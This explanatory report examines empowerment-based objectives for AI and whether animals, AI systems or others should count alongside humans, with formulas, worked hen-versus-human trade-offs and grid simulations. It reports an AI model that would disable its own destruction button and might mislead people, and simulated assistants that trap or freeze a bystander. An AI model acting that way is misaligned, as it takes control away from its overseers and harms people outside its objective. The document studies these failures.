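# Should an AI empower only humans? The objections to counting other beings

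## What an empowerment target is, and who could be counted in it

An empowerment target is an objective for an AI system to preserve or increase the empowerment of some set of beings. A being's empowerment is its ability to bring about a range of outcomes through its own actions. The idea comes from information theory and robotics. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, and later researchers turned it into a goal that a machine could pursue on behalf of others. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes it as a guide for robots that live among people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines an objective for AI based on the power of whole populations.

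Those populations are human. The beneficiary set of a target is the set of beings whose empowerment it counts. A humans-only target includes only humans, while a wide target also includes some non-humans or the dead. Whether the set should be limited to humans is a separate question from whether empowerment is a good aim, but it's hard to judge who belongs in the set without some sense of what the aim involves in practice.

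### Power, preferences and welfare in one household

Suppose Marta, who is 78, lives in a ground-floor flat with her dog and a household robot. Boxes block the hallway, and she is too weak to move them.

If the robot aims to satisfy Marta's preferences, it has to work out what she wants. It has watched her go to the kitchen most mornings, so it fetches her tea. If it aims to promote her welfare, it has to work out what is good for her. Her doctor worries about her blood sugar and the garden step is icy, so it hides the biscuits and keeps the garden door shut. If it aims to empower her, it clears the boxes and fits a handrail. She can then choose whether to go to the kitchen, the garden or the street, and whether to eat the biscuits.

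The blocked hallway example comes from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), who noted in *AvE* that a robot could also pick the person up and carry them. That might well be the right thing to do on some days, but it leaves the person passive and the hallway still blocked. Researchers formally measure empowerment in bits. Someone who can reliably choose among four rooms has two bits, and someone stuck in one room has none. Options that lead nowhere new don't add to the total. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls several doors, and opening one that is too small for the person, or one that leads to the same place as another, doesn't increase the person's empowerment.

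The main reason to prefer this to giving people what they want is that what they want is hard to find out. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people pursue their own stated goals poorly, don't know their goals, or change them. Heitzig and Potham add that behaviour may not reveal a person's goals even in principle, since different goals can produce the same behaviour. A robot can clear the hallway without working out anyone's goals.

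Du and colleagues tested how well an assistant can help a person whose goal it has to guess. In their simulation, heavy blocks hem in a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and an assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. When the assistant chose between two candidate goals and one of them was the true one, guessing worked every time, in about 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was the true goal, the success rate fell to 55%, and when every square was a candidate it fell to 50%. In the failures, the assistant would push a block on top of the true goal, the person would stop next to it and wait, and the waiting gave the assistant no new evidence. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps. The case for empowerment therefore depends on the assistant knowing little about the person's possible goals,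 because guessing is better when they are few and known.

Some evidence also comes from real users. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the next choice was hard to predict, leaving that choice to the programmer. They used only code that people had already written, with no ratings of the assistant. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study was small and concerned programmers' convenience, so it provides little evidence about whether the same aim would protect a society's control over its own future, which is the goal of the more ambitious proposals.

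Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest version of the claim. Cannell argues that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence make nearly any long-term goal easier to reach, so a safe AI can just supply those without a detailed model of human values. Heitzig and Potham are more careful. They take it as a working hypothesis that an AI could be both safe and useful without knowing anything about anyone's actual goals, and they suggest a middle course in which the AI slowly learns which goals are likely.

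Empowering a person can conflict with doing what they ask. In one test in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of evaluations for AI assistants, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question such as overfitting in linear regression. The assistant scores well if it helps the student think without giving away the answer, which is what the student asked for. A student who wants only the answer is a harder case, because giving it satisfies the preference but may leave the student less able later. It therefore matters a great deal how far ahead the AI looks. Salge and Polani concede that their robot, which looks only a few steps ahead, would fail to recognize the value of a law that limits freedom now to prevent damage later.

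Some researchers defend welfare as a target. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively support "human and ecological flourishing". They warn that without room for people's own ideas of a good life, the programme could turn into paternalism, the kind illustrated by Marta's hidden biscuits. They therefore want users and communities to authorise the guidance they receive, which brings the proposal somewhat closer to empowerment. By including "ecological" flourishing, the proposal also extends beyond humans, which most empowerment proposals have not done.

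### Promoting power, protecting, giving a say

A being can figure in an AI's objective in three ways. The AI may promote the being's power, the AI may protect it from harm, or the being may have a say in what the AI does. People confuse these three, which causes much of the disagreement over non-humans.

In Marta's household, they are easy to tell apart. The robot can increase the dog's power by fitting a flap in the garden door so that it comes and goes as it likes, and can protect the dog by taking care not to step on it, but the dog has no say in decisions such as the rent. The landlord does have a say, because the robot needs his or her permission to drill holes for the handrail, but making the landlord more powerful is not part of the robot's job. A visiting grandchild gets full protection, a growing share of power and very little say. Myers and colleagues compare a good AI to a parent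 who equips a child to make its own decisions, and such a parent increases the child's power while still running the house.

Technical designs also separate these roles. Salge and Polani give their robot three quantities to maximise: its own empowerment, the human's empowerment, and the human's influence over the robot. The robot's own power therefore counts, as a stand-in for self-preservation, because a broken robot can't help anyone. The third quantity is the closest to a say in what the robot does, and it belongs to the human.

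So an objection to one role may not apply to the others. If someone holds that animals can't take part in politics, that is a reason not to give the dog a say, but it doesn't count against putting a flap in the door for it. Someone who fears what an AI system would do with more power has a reason not to promote that power, but could consistently think it wrong to cause the system distress, if it can feel any.

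### The candidates

The table lists the usual candidates for the beneficiary set and what each role could mean for them. A proxy, in the last column, is a person or institution that acts on behalf of a being that cannot act or speak for itself.

| Candidate | Promoting its power | Protecting it from harm | Giving it a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans | More goals within reach | No injury, theft or confinement | Consent, votes, the right to correct the AI |
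| Animals | Room to move, a choice of food and company | No cruelty or needless killing | A human proxy |
| AI systems | More resources, more freedom to act | No distress, if they can suffer | A veto over changes to themselves |
| Aliens, if there are any | Freedom to carry out their own plans | No attack, no contamination | Negotiation |
| Ecosystems and species | Unclear: it is hard to say what a river's actions are | No pollution, no extinction | A proxy, such as a guardian for a river |
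| The dead | Unclear: they no longer act | Care for their remains and reputation | A will and an executor |

Counting humans also raises boundary problems. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes at large scale over "who counts as human" and over population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how to weigh those who might never exist. Identifying humans is also a practical problem, since Salge and Polani's robot has to detect the human in the scene and model what that human can perceive and do before it can help.

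The basic measure can also be applied to animals and machines. Myers and colleagues need only one structural assumption, that the environment contains actions the human takes, and they note that the measure is well defined for any agent. Cannell quotes a passage from the original 2005 paper that gives a bacterium seeking sugar, a chimpanzee seeking status and a person seeking money as examples of the same striving for more options. Counting only humans is therefore the designer's choice. This doesn't show that the choice is bad, because being able to measure a bacterium's power is not a reason to care about it.

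Such a reason requires a view about moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Two tests for who counts as a moral patient give different answers. Brian Kateman (2024), in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, wants AI to consider any entity that can feel pleasure or pain, which includes farmed animals and excludes rivers and unfeeling software. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, a forum post that its writers call extremely speculative, starts from agency, so it can include intelligent agents that feel nothing. Empowerment fits better with agency, since a being that feels but can do very little will always score low on it. The dead score lowest, and Cannell observes that even an agent about to die has almost no empowerment left.

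### Four objections to a wider circle

The objections to counting anyone but humans come in four main kinds. Here is each at its strongest.

The objection from human distinctiveness is that only humans, as far as anyone knows, form plans for a whole life, weigh reasons for and against them, and answer to one another for what they do. On this view, these abilities are what make power over one's future worth having. More options for an animal or a machine would lack that value, so whatever humans owe it (food, space, freedom from pain) is not empowerment.

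One objection to counting other beings is based on reciprocity. People can safely increase one another's power because they can make promises, keep to shared rules and answer for breaking them. A being that can't take on obligations offers no such assurance about what it will do with more power. A capable AI that could take on obligations but doesn't need to is even less reassuring.

To be democratically legitimate, an AI that shapes whole societies needs authority from the people who live under it, and those people disagree deeply about what they owe to animals, machines and landscapes. A developer who writes one answer into the AI's objective takes the decision away from them, perhaps for good, even if the answer is correct.

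Dilution is the loss of protection that humans are said to suffer when more beings count. The AI may weigh each added being's claims against those of humans. Animals already outnumber people many times over, and copies of AI systems might one day do so too. Humans could then gradually lose their power even though the system did exactly what its designers specified.

Some people already accept the outcome behind that last worry. Kateman quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who says that human interests under a benevolent superintelligence "might sometimes be outweighed" and that this would still be a good outcome. Kateman agrees, and says such an AI might close the zoos, ban animal testing, and destroy nonessential ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. But these are consequences of a wide target for welfare. Destroying an animal's habitat may spare it pain, but it also removes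 nearly everything the animal could do. A wide empowerment target would therefore weigh heavily against destroying the habitat, so dilution needs to be tested separately for empowerment.

The objections also apply to different roles. The legitimacy objection is about who has a say over the objective, and a public vote for a wide target answers it. The distinctiveness and dilution objections apply to promoting power, and they mostly don't affect a duty to avoid cruelty. The reciprocity objection applies most broadly, since some versions of it make every moral claim depend on mutual agreement.

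A humans-only target can still protect nonhumans, because humans who keep their power may use it to protect animals or rivers. This is called indirect inclusion. Its most ambitious form is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what living humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and reasoned better.

### Safer, or only narrower

Much of the appeal of a humans-only target is that it sounds like the cautious option. A fair test of whether it is would compare it with a wide target that has a human floor, a constraint that human power may not fall below a set level, whoever else counts. Showing that it is more cautious than a wide target with no special provision for humans would prove little.

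A humans-only target is safer than a wide target with a human floor if it makes humans less likely to lose power or makes their losses less severe. If the wide target with that floor protects humans equally well, the humans-only target is only narrower. In Marta's flat, the floor is a rule that she must never be able to reach fewer rooms than she can today. The robot may fit the dog flap, but it may not let the dog use the bedroom if that shuts Marta out. If the rule holds, a robot that ignores the dog's power keeps Marta no safer, and the restriction's only effect is that the dog doesn't get a flap.

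That argument depends heavily on the rule holding. Heitzig and Potham mention using long-term human power as a constraint, for instance that it must not drop below its starting value, and they warn that an AI might find no course of action that satisfies it. A designer could also set the minimum too low, measure human power badly, or apply the minimum only to humanity's total power, which would let some people lose power while others gain it. Each of these problems would favor the humans-only target unless that target shares it, as it would with a bad measure of human power.

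Empowering only humans also carries risks. In one of their simplified models, Heitzig and Potham find that an AI devoted to human power would usually let a human pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. They also think it might mislead people about one another's behaviour where accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals.

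The test can be inconclusive, for instance if one target makes the loss of human power rarer but worse when it happens. It also tests only safety, so someone who thinks that only human power has value, or that only voters may decide to count other beings, could accept that a humans-only target is merely narrower and still want it.

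## What the formulas do when more beings are counted

Adding beneficiaries may reduce the protection humans get, depending on how the AI measures each beneficiary's power and how it combines those measurements into one number. Researchers have published formulas for both steps, so we can quantify the dilution objection. Most of the problem comes from how the measurements are combined.

### Counting options in bits

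Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. In information theory, a channel connects a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that can get through. Here the agent is at both ends: it sends by acting and receives by sensing what its actions brought about. Its empowerment, looking n steps ahead, is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what it senses afterwards:

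E = max MI(next n actions; sensor state after n steps)

MI is mutual information, which here means how much the sensor state reveals about the actions that led to it. The maximum is over every way the agent might choose its actions, so E measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives a small example. At each step, an agent on an endless square grid can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 squares, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 (3.7 bits), and after five steps in any of 61 (5.9 bits). An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers the figure slightly. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up.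 If the agent can't perceive the box, the figure stays at 5.9 bits.

Unreliable actions count for less. Suppose a hen can peck one of two levers, and each lever delivers its own food nine times in ten and the other lever's food otherwise. Two perfectly reliable levers would give the hen 1 bit, but these give it about 0.53 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that one could in principle use the measure to compare the average empowerment of different organisms. In practice the comparison requires choices, because the value depends on how far ahead one looks and on what the agent can sense, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open*. A ten-second horizon captures most of what a hen can do with a feeder but almost nothing of what a person can do with a savings account. The measure also applies to one agent at a time and includes no rule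 for combining a person's bits with a hen's.

### From goals to one figure for a population

Heitzig and Potham give such a rule for humans. They also replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals, because they think power is largely the ability to attain goals and because channel capacity doesn't account for people's mistakes. Their robot has a list of possible goals for each person and a model of how that person would behave while pursuing each one. From these it calculates three quantities in turn.

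The first is goal-attainment capability, C, which is the probability that the person reaches a given goal, discounted for delay. If the goal already holds, C is 1, and if the person can't reach it, C is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, someone two steps from the garden has a C of about 0.98 for being in it. If there is an even chance that the gate is locked for good, C is about 0.49. The calculation includes how the robot and other people will behave, so their help raises C.

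Individual power, I, combines a person's capabilities across all the possible goals:

I = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring favours goals that the person can reach reliably. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, which agrees with counting rooms, so someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes at 50% each. Squaring each 50% gives a quarter, the four quarters add up to 1, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits.

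The last of the three is present aggregate power, P:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over members, of 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the formula favours the weak. At ξ = 1, each member adds 2^(−I) to the sum, which is 1 divided by their effective number of options. Someone with 10 bits, or 1,024 options, adds 1/1,024, while someone with 2 bits, or 4 options, adds 1/4. The minus sign means that a bigger sum gives a lower P. The sum is therefore a total of disempowerment, and weak members supply nearly all of it.

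Heitzig and Potham derive this shape from axioms, three of which matter most here. Anonymity requires that P depend only on how many members have each level of power, not on which members they are. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger member to a weaker one, provided the weaker one doesn't end up ahead. Disempowerment focus requires that adding an all-powerful member leave P unchanged. There are also some more technical axioms, such as that scaling down everybody's capabilities by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Together, the axioms allow only the exponential form above, with ξ still to be chosen.

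Corollary 4.1 of the paper shows how far this protects someone with a single bit left, that is, one last choice between two things. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking that last bit away. At ξ = 1 this guarantee covers only one other person. Two others can make up for the loss if each rises from 1 bit to 3, since the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The guarantee covers seven others at ξ = 3 and 127 at ξ = 7. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 to provide this guarantee, and linked it to the idea that each individual has some minimal rights. They now concede that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they still defend it on the same ground.

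The robot acts on a long-term figure, L, rather than on P directly. L combines P across future moments and across the different ways the future might go, with extra weight on the bad ones.

### Ten humans and a hundred hens

The derivation of P does not assume that the members are human, so a designer could put hens on the list and apply the same formula. The figures for humans and hens below are this report's own calculations, with ξ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

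For ten humans with 10 bits each, the sum is 10/1,024 and P is about 6.7. If 100 hens are also counted, each has 2 bits because it can reliably get to a feeder, a perch, a nest box or a dust bath. The hens add 100/4, or 25, to the sum, and P drops to about −4.6.

The lower figure has not harmed any human so far, but counting the hens also changes which trades are worthwhile for the AI. One extra bit for one hen, from 4 options to 8, takes 1/8 off the sum. One extra bit for all ten humans takes off 10/2,048, or about 1/205, so the hen's bit counts about 26 times as much as the ten human bits together. Taking all 10 bits from one human raises that person's term from 1/1,024 to 1, while giving one extra bit to each of eight hens takes 1 off the sum. Together, these changes lower the sum by 1/1,024, so the AI would find the trade very slightly worthwhile.

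Smaller losses spread over everyone are even easier to offset. If all ten humans fall from 10 bits to 3, or from 1,024 options to 8, the sum rises by about 1.24. One extra bit for each of ten hens offsets that rise. The same gain for eight hens offsets one person's ruin, so adding two more, for ten hens in all, is enough to offset a steep decline for the whole group. Anyone who worries mainly about a gradual loss of human power should find this the more troubling of the two results.

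If the 100 hens are replaced with 100 humans who have 2 bits each, perhaps prisoners who can choose among four activities, all the numbers stay the same because of the anonymity axiom. An AI with a humans-only target would accept the ruin of one free person in return for one extra bit for each of eight prisoners. So the trade comes from how the formula adds up power, not from the species of the weak members.

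Some readers will think the formula is roughly right about the prisoners, since inequality aversion is meant to help the worst off first. Someone who accepts it for prisoners but rejects it for hens needs a moral reason to treat a hen's options differently, because there is none in the mathematics. Others will think that eight small gains should never justify one total loss, even among humans. They object to P itself, and their objection still applies if the hens are left out.

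These figures show which trade-offs the formulas allow, but not how often an AI would face such a choice. Giving hens a bigger run, for example, rarely requires anyone to lose everything.

A second kind of dilution involves no trade. Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses its actions randomly, with higher probability for those that score better, and a parameter, β_r, controls how strongly it favors them. They keep β_r finite because the power measure will have flaws, and a robot that fully maximized the measure might exploit them.

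Suppose the robot must choose between two actions that are identical except that one strips a human of all 10 bits of power and benefits nobody. Take a single step, with the remaining parameters of L at 1 and β_r at 5, the value from the 2025 paper's simulation. With only the ten humans on the list, the harmful action multiplies the sum by about 103, and the robot picks it roughly once in 12 billion times. With the hens on the list as well, the same action raises the sum by only 4%, and the robot picks it 45% of the time. The hens' power is the same whichever action the robot picks, but counting them makes the human's loss small relative to the sum.

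Any version of this objective that covered a town would have to deal with this problem, even if it left out hens and other animals. On a humans-only list of ten thousand people with 10 bits each, the robot would pick the harmful action 38% of the time. A designer could raise β_r as the list gets longer, but that brings back the risk of over-optimization that the limit was meant to avoid.

### Strong newcomers, weak newcomers and missing members

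Very powerful newcomers have almost no effect on P. Adding a thousand AI systems with 30 bits each to the ten humans increases the sum by less than a millionth and lowers P by about 0.0001. The AI would gain almost nothing by making these newcomers stronger, so under this formula there is little reason to fear that counting powerful machines would lead it to serve them at human expense.

The machines could still do harm through their own actions. If they bought up the land that people live on, people would be less able to reach their goals, and the AI would register a loss of human power whether or not the machines were counted.

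Weak newcomers dominate P, and they do so more as their number grows. A thousand copies of a program with 2 bits each would add 250 to the sum, ten times as much as the hens. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that software needs only available hardware to reproduce quickly and exactly, so the number of copies could grow fast.

Removing any member also raises P, because every member adds something to the sum and P rises as the sum shrinks. Removing one hen takes 1/4 off the sum, twice as much as giving that hen an extra bit would. Removing all 100 hens brings P back from −4.6 to 6.7. Even removing one of the ten humans raises P slightly, from 6.68 to 6.83. If a death took a member off the list, the AI would have a reason to let the weak die, or to kill them.

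Heitzig and Potham's model doesn't create this incentive as written, because the set of humans is fixed and the robot compares different futures for the same people. Only one axiom, disempowerment focus, involves an additional member, and that member is all-powerful. The proof uses a single formula for groups of any size, without defining what it would mean for a member to leave. The natural reading is that someone who dies stays in the set.

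What the dead would add to the sum depends on how much power they have. Measured by channel capacity, they have none. Klyubin and colleagues reason that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead, and Salge and colleagues treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to death. If the dead also have zero power as measured by I, a dead member adds 1 to the sum, the most that any member can add. A hen's death then raises the sum by 3/4, which gives the AI a strong reason to prevent the death.

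So a designer who uses P for hens should keep the dead on the list, but hens die young, and every dead hen would permanently add 1. The AI could not change those terms, and they would make every loss to the living look smaller, just as the hens did in the choice between two actions. If each new hen with 2 bits joins the list and adds 1/4, the AI does better by preventing the hatching, but a fixed list has no obvious place for chicks that might or might not exist. With a farm flock, these questions of population ethics would arise within months.

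An appendix to the paper describes a different order of calculation that might suit short-lived animals better. The AI first works out each individual's power across the rest of its life, with a discount that can reflect life expectancy, and then combines the results for all individuals. This avoids judging a hen by a human timescale, but someone still has to decide which hens to count.

### Plain sums, weights and floors

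The table compares several ways a designer could count hens and still avoid the eight-hen trade, using the same ten humans and 100 hens.

| Rule | Value of one bit for a hen, in bits for one human | Hens that must each gain one bit to offset one human's loss of all 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of everyone's bits | 1 | 10 |
| P, with ξ = 1 | 256 | 8 |
| P, with each hen weighted at 1/256 | 1 | 2,046 |
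| P, with a floor of 10 bits for each human | 256 | No number is enough |

The simplest alternative is to add up everyone's bits. Small gains for hens no longer count for more than small gains for humans, but the protection for the last bit disappears, because one hen's extra bit offsets a human's loss of their only remaining choice. A plain sum also fails when a newcomer can gain a great deal. If a machine could gain 101 bits from resources that the ten humans use, the AI would take everything from all ten to provide them. P prevents this, because a member who already has 10 bits can never take more than 1/1,024 off P's sum, but it fails when there are many weak newcomers.

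Raising ξ while keeping P makes people's last few options safer, but it gives the AI less reason than before to protect the rest of their power. At ξ = 4, no gain for the 100 hens can make up for one human losing all power. But the upper part of a person's power then counts for almost nothing, so one extra bit for a single hen outweighs all ten humans falling from 10 bits to 3.

A species weight multiplies each hen's term by a fraction. In this example, a weight of 1/256 makes a hen's bit worth the same as a human's. It has the same effect as crediting every hen with 8 more bits than it has. The hundred hens can then never offset the ruin of one human. But the right weight depends on the number of hens. A flock of 25,600 at a weight of 1/256 adds 25 to the sum, the same as the original hundred added at full weight. The designer could shrink the weight as the flock grows, but then each hen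 counts for less because there are more of them, which is hard to justify if a hen matters for its own sake.

Using weights also means giving up anonymity. That might be acceptable, but the designer would need a reason for discounting a hen with four options that doesn't apply equally to a human with four options. Weights on hens also wouldn't protect the free person whom the AI might sacrifice to the prisoners.

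A floor on human power is applied before the sum. The robot first discards every action that would take human power below the set level, then looks for the best remaining action for humans and hens together. The number of hens doesn't affect the first step. The floor also solves the problem with the robot's softer preferences, since the robot never takes an action it has ruled out.

Heitzig and Potham give a formula for such a constraint. An action is permissible only if, in expectation, long-term human power afterwards is at least as good as if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. They suggest that an AI could help its current user within that limit. The AI could instead pursue a wide target within it, though they don't propose this.

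A floor on aggregate human power gives individuals substantial protection only in small groups. At ξ = 1, P can't exceed the power of the weakest member. If the AI has to keep the ten humans' own P at 6.68, none of them can fall below 6.68 bits, however much the others gain. With 1,000 humans at 10 bits each, though, P starts at only about 0.03. One person can then fall from 10 bits to 1 without breaching the floor, as long as the other 999 each gain slightly more than one bit. To protect individuals in a large population, the floor has to apply to each person separately, which makes it more likely that the AI will have no permissible action.

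The level of the floor matters because, above it, a human's bit still counts for only 1/256 of a hen's. Suppose the floor is 5 bits per person. If all ten humans drop from 10 bits to 5, the sum rises by about 0.3, and one extra bit for each of three hens is enough to offset that. Wherever humans and hens compete for the same land or money, the AI will tend to push the humans down to the floor, so a low floor would in practice become the normal level for humans. Setting it at what people have today prevents such losses, but humans would still get little of any future gains that hens could also use. A humans-only target would leave all of those gains to humans.

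### What the AI would have to know about a hen

The 2 bits per hen used so far is an assumption. To calculate the figure, the AI would need a list of the hen's possible goals and a model of how the hen would pursue each one. The list has to be broad, because one axiom requires every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on each member's list. This requirement also keeps a member's power from falling below zero.

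For humans, Heitzig and Potham hope to get the goals from language models, which have learned from text about what people want. They expect statistical data about people in general to be enough, without data on particular individuals. For hens, a language model could provide only what humans have written about them. The AI would have to rely mostly on watching hens, and a hen's behaviour, like a person's, can fit many goals.

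The behaviour model needs more than goals. In Heitzig and Potham's sketch, a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and their beliefs about how others will behave reflect social norms. To model hens, a designer would have to replace those norms with something like a pecking order and estimate how reliably a hen picks the action that gets it what it wants.

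That last estimate has a large effect, because mistakes limit how much a being can do with extra options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ζ = 2, the best number of options for someone who makes mistakes is roughly e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 3, that is about 19 options, which give 2.4 bits, while at β = 1 it is 2 options, which give only 0.1 bits. An AI that underrated hens in this way would see each of them as nearly powerless, so they would weigh heavily in the sum. It would also conclude that offering them more choices hardly helps.

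Channel capacity requires less information, because an AI could calculate it from what a hen can do, what it can sense and how its surroundings respond, without a list of the hen's goals. But the result measures what a perfectly competent agent could do in the hen's body, which may be far more than any hen manages.

With a goal-based measure, the figure also depends on how finely the AI divides up the hen's goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that, for humans, some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. Suppose the AI's model distinguishes 16 spots at the feeder, 16 on the perch, and so on. The hen now has 64 goals within reach and 6 bits, although nothing in the barn has changed. The hundred hens' share of the sum drops from 25 to about 1.6. Offsetting the ruin of one human would then take one extra bit for each of 128 hens,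 more than the hundred there are.

Heitzig and Potham would fix this by dropping the separate list and treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal. Humans and hens would then share one list, but the model could cause the same problem. A hen's power would depend on how much detail the model contains about barns, and the model's designers will probably have put far more work into streets and offices.

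## Simulations in which an assistant leaves someone out

The calculations with humans and hens involved beings that the AI counts, but a being it doesn't count can also lose power, just by being in the same place. If Marta's robot clears her hallway by stacking the boxes outside her neighbour's door, Marta gains access to a few rooms and the neighbour can't get out. Because the robot's objective doesn't include the neighbour, it can cause this harm without intending to.

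Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated situations of this kind in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Their revised version, with Zhang as a fourth author, is titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Most earlier experiments, such as the one in which an assistant moves blocks for a hemmed-in person, had one assistant and one person, so nobody else could lose anything.

### One user and one bystander

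Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contains an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. The assistant is there to help only the user. Both people follow a standard path-planning program towards their own goals, and they can't move boxes or walk through each other. In the example grids, both people have the same star as their goal, but they don't compete for it, because they can stand on it together and each gets a separate reward for arriving.

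The assistant can't see either person's goal. It learns by trial and error, and its only reward is an estimate of how much the user can do. Yang and colleagues tried four estimates. One is empowerment itself. To compute it, the program simulates each move the user could make, lets everyone act at random for several steps, and measures how much the user's final position reveals about that first move. The other three measure how widely the user's final positions vary, how many different squares the user can reach, and how unpredictable the final position is.

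Bystander disempowerment means that the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with later steps discounted. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. A bystander who starts out badly off and stays that way doesn't count as disempowered, because the definition covers only changes the assistant causes.

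### The hallway, move by move

In the first example grid, the assistant has a body. It can walk and push or pull a box next to it. Each person has to touch a key and then reach the star.

1. At the start, the user is stuck in a corner. The bystander is in a narrow hallway and has more empowerment than the user.
2. The assistant pushes a box to its right. The user can now leave the corner, so the assistant's reward goes up.
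3. The box now blocks the way out of the hallway. The bystander can't shift it and can't get out.
4. The assistant could pull the box back, but nothing in its reward depends on the bystander. It leaves the box where it is.

Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box, so the bystander's loss did not help the user. The program's method of estimating empowerment may also have made the assistant more likely to choose the harmful move. It models other people as moving at random, and since people can't walk through each other, a bystander shut in a hallway is one less obstacle for the user.

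The other three example grids change what the assistant can do. An assistant that can push boxes but not pull them helps the user less, yet harms the bystander about as much and may be unable to undo the damage. An assistant without a body can move any box from a distance and can't get in anyone's way itself, but it still disempowers the bystander. In the last grid, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do this increasingly often during training, although it was never directly rewarded for freezing. The bystander lost power under all four estimates in all four grids.

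### When the harm has to happen

The first version of the paper left the general conditions for disempowerment to future work, and the revision adds a theorem about them. Yang and colleagues define a local tradeoff action as a move that, compared with another move available at that moment, raises the user's empowerment by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. In the theorem, η is how much more often the trained assistant picks such moves than the reference assistant does, and ε is the most empowerment that the rest of its behaviour could restore to the bystander. If η × δ is greater than ε, the assistant disempowers the bystander.

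Suppose an assistant closes off a hallway three more times per run than the reference assistant, and the bystander loses half a bit each time. That is a loss of 1.5 bits per run. If the assistant's other actions can give back at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off.

The theorem is nearly a tautology, since it amounts to saying that the bystander loses if the losses exceed the gains. It is useful because it shows that the bystander can lose even if the two people don't want incompatible things and the assistant doesn't gain from the bystander's loss as such. It is enough that the assistant can close a bottleneck, that closing it helps the user more than leaving it open, and that the assistant keeps closing it. The theorem doesn't show how often real surroundings meet these conditions.

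### What lies behind the 27 to 96%

To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues had a program generate new grids and counted how many led to disempowerment. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, 27 to 56% of the grids did, depending on the setting. When it used goal inference, which means working out what the user wants and helping with that, 49 to 96% did. The 96% comes from a goal-inferring assistant that could also freeze the bystander.

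In these grids, helping one person towards one goal tended to be worse for the bystander than widening that person's options. A plausible reason is that an assistant heading for a single destination has no use for anything off the route, and a bystander on the route is an obstacle. The highest figure is therefore not evidence against empowerment in particular.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the program builds its grids. It scatters walls at random, then looks for a starting square where boxes can trap the user, and puts boxes there. It gives the bystander a goal within reach and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. If the bystander's goal is unreachable, the program discards the attempt. Every grid therefore starts with a trapped user and a free bystander, so the assistant has a strong reason to move boxes and the bystander has plenty to lose. The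 percentages are rates for situations of that kind, and a house or a hospital ward where nobody starts out trapped could have a much lower rate. Even in these grids, an empowerment-maximising assistant left the bystander no worse off in 44 to 73% of cases.

The paper has another result of about 96%, which is easy to confuse with the first. Yang and colleagues moved the key and the star around the hallway grid to make 110 versions, and an empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, so the result shows that the harm doesn't depend on where people want to go, but it gives little evidence about how many hallways have the problem.

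### What it cost to count the bystander

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise joint empowerment, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They didn't expect this to fully solve the problem, but it did better than they expected. In the 106 versions of the hallway where the original assistant did harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%.

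Across the same 106 versions, the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the original assistant, but the user's was significantly lower. In the one version that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

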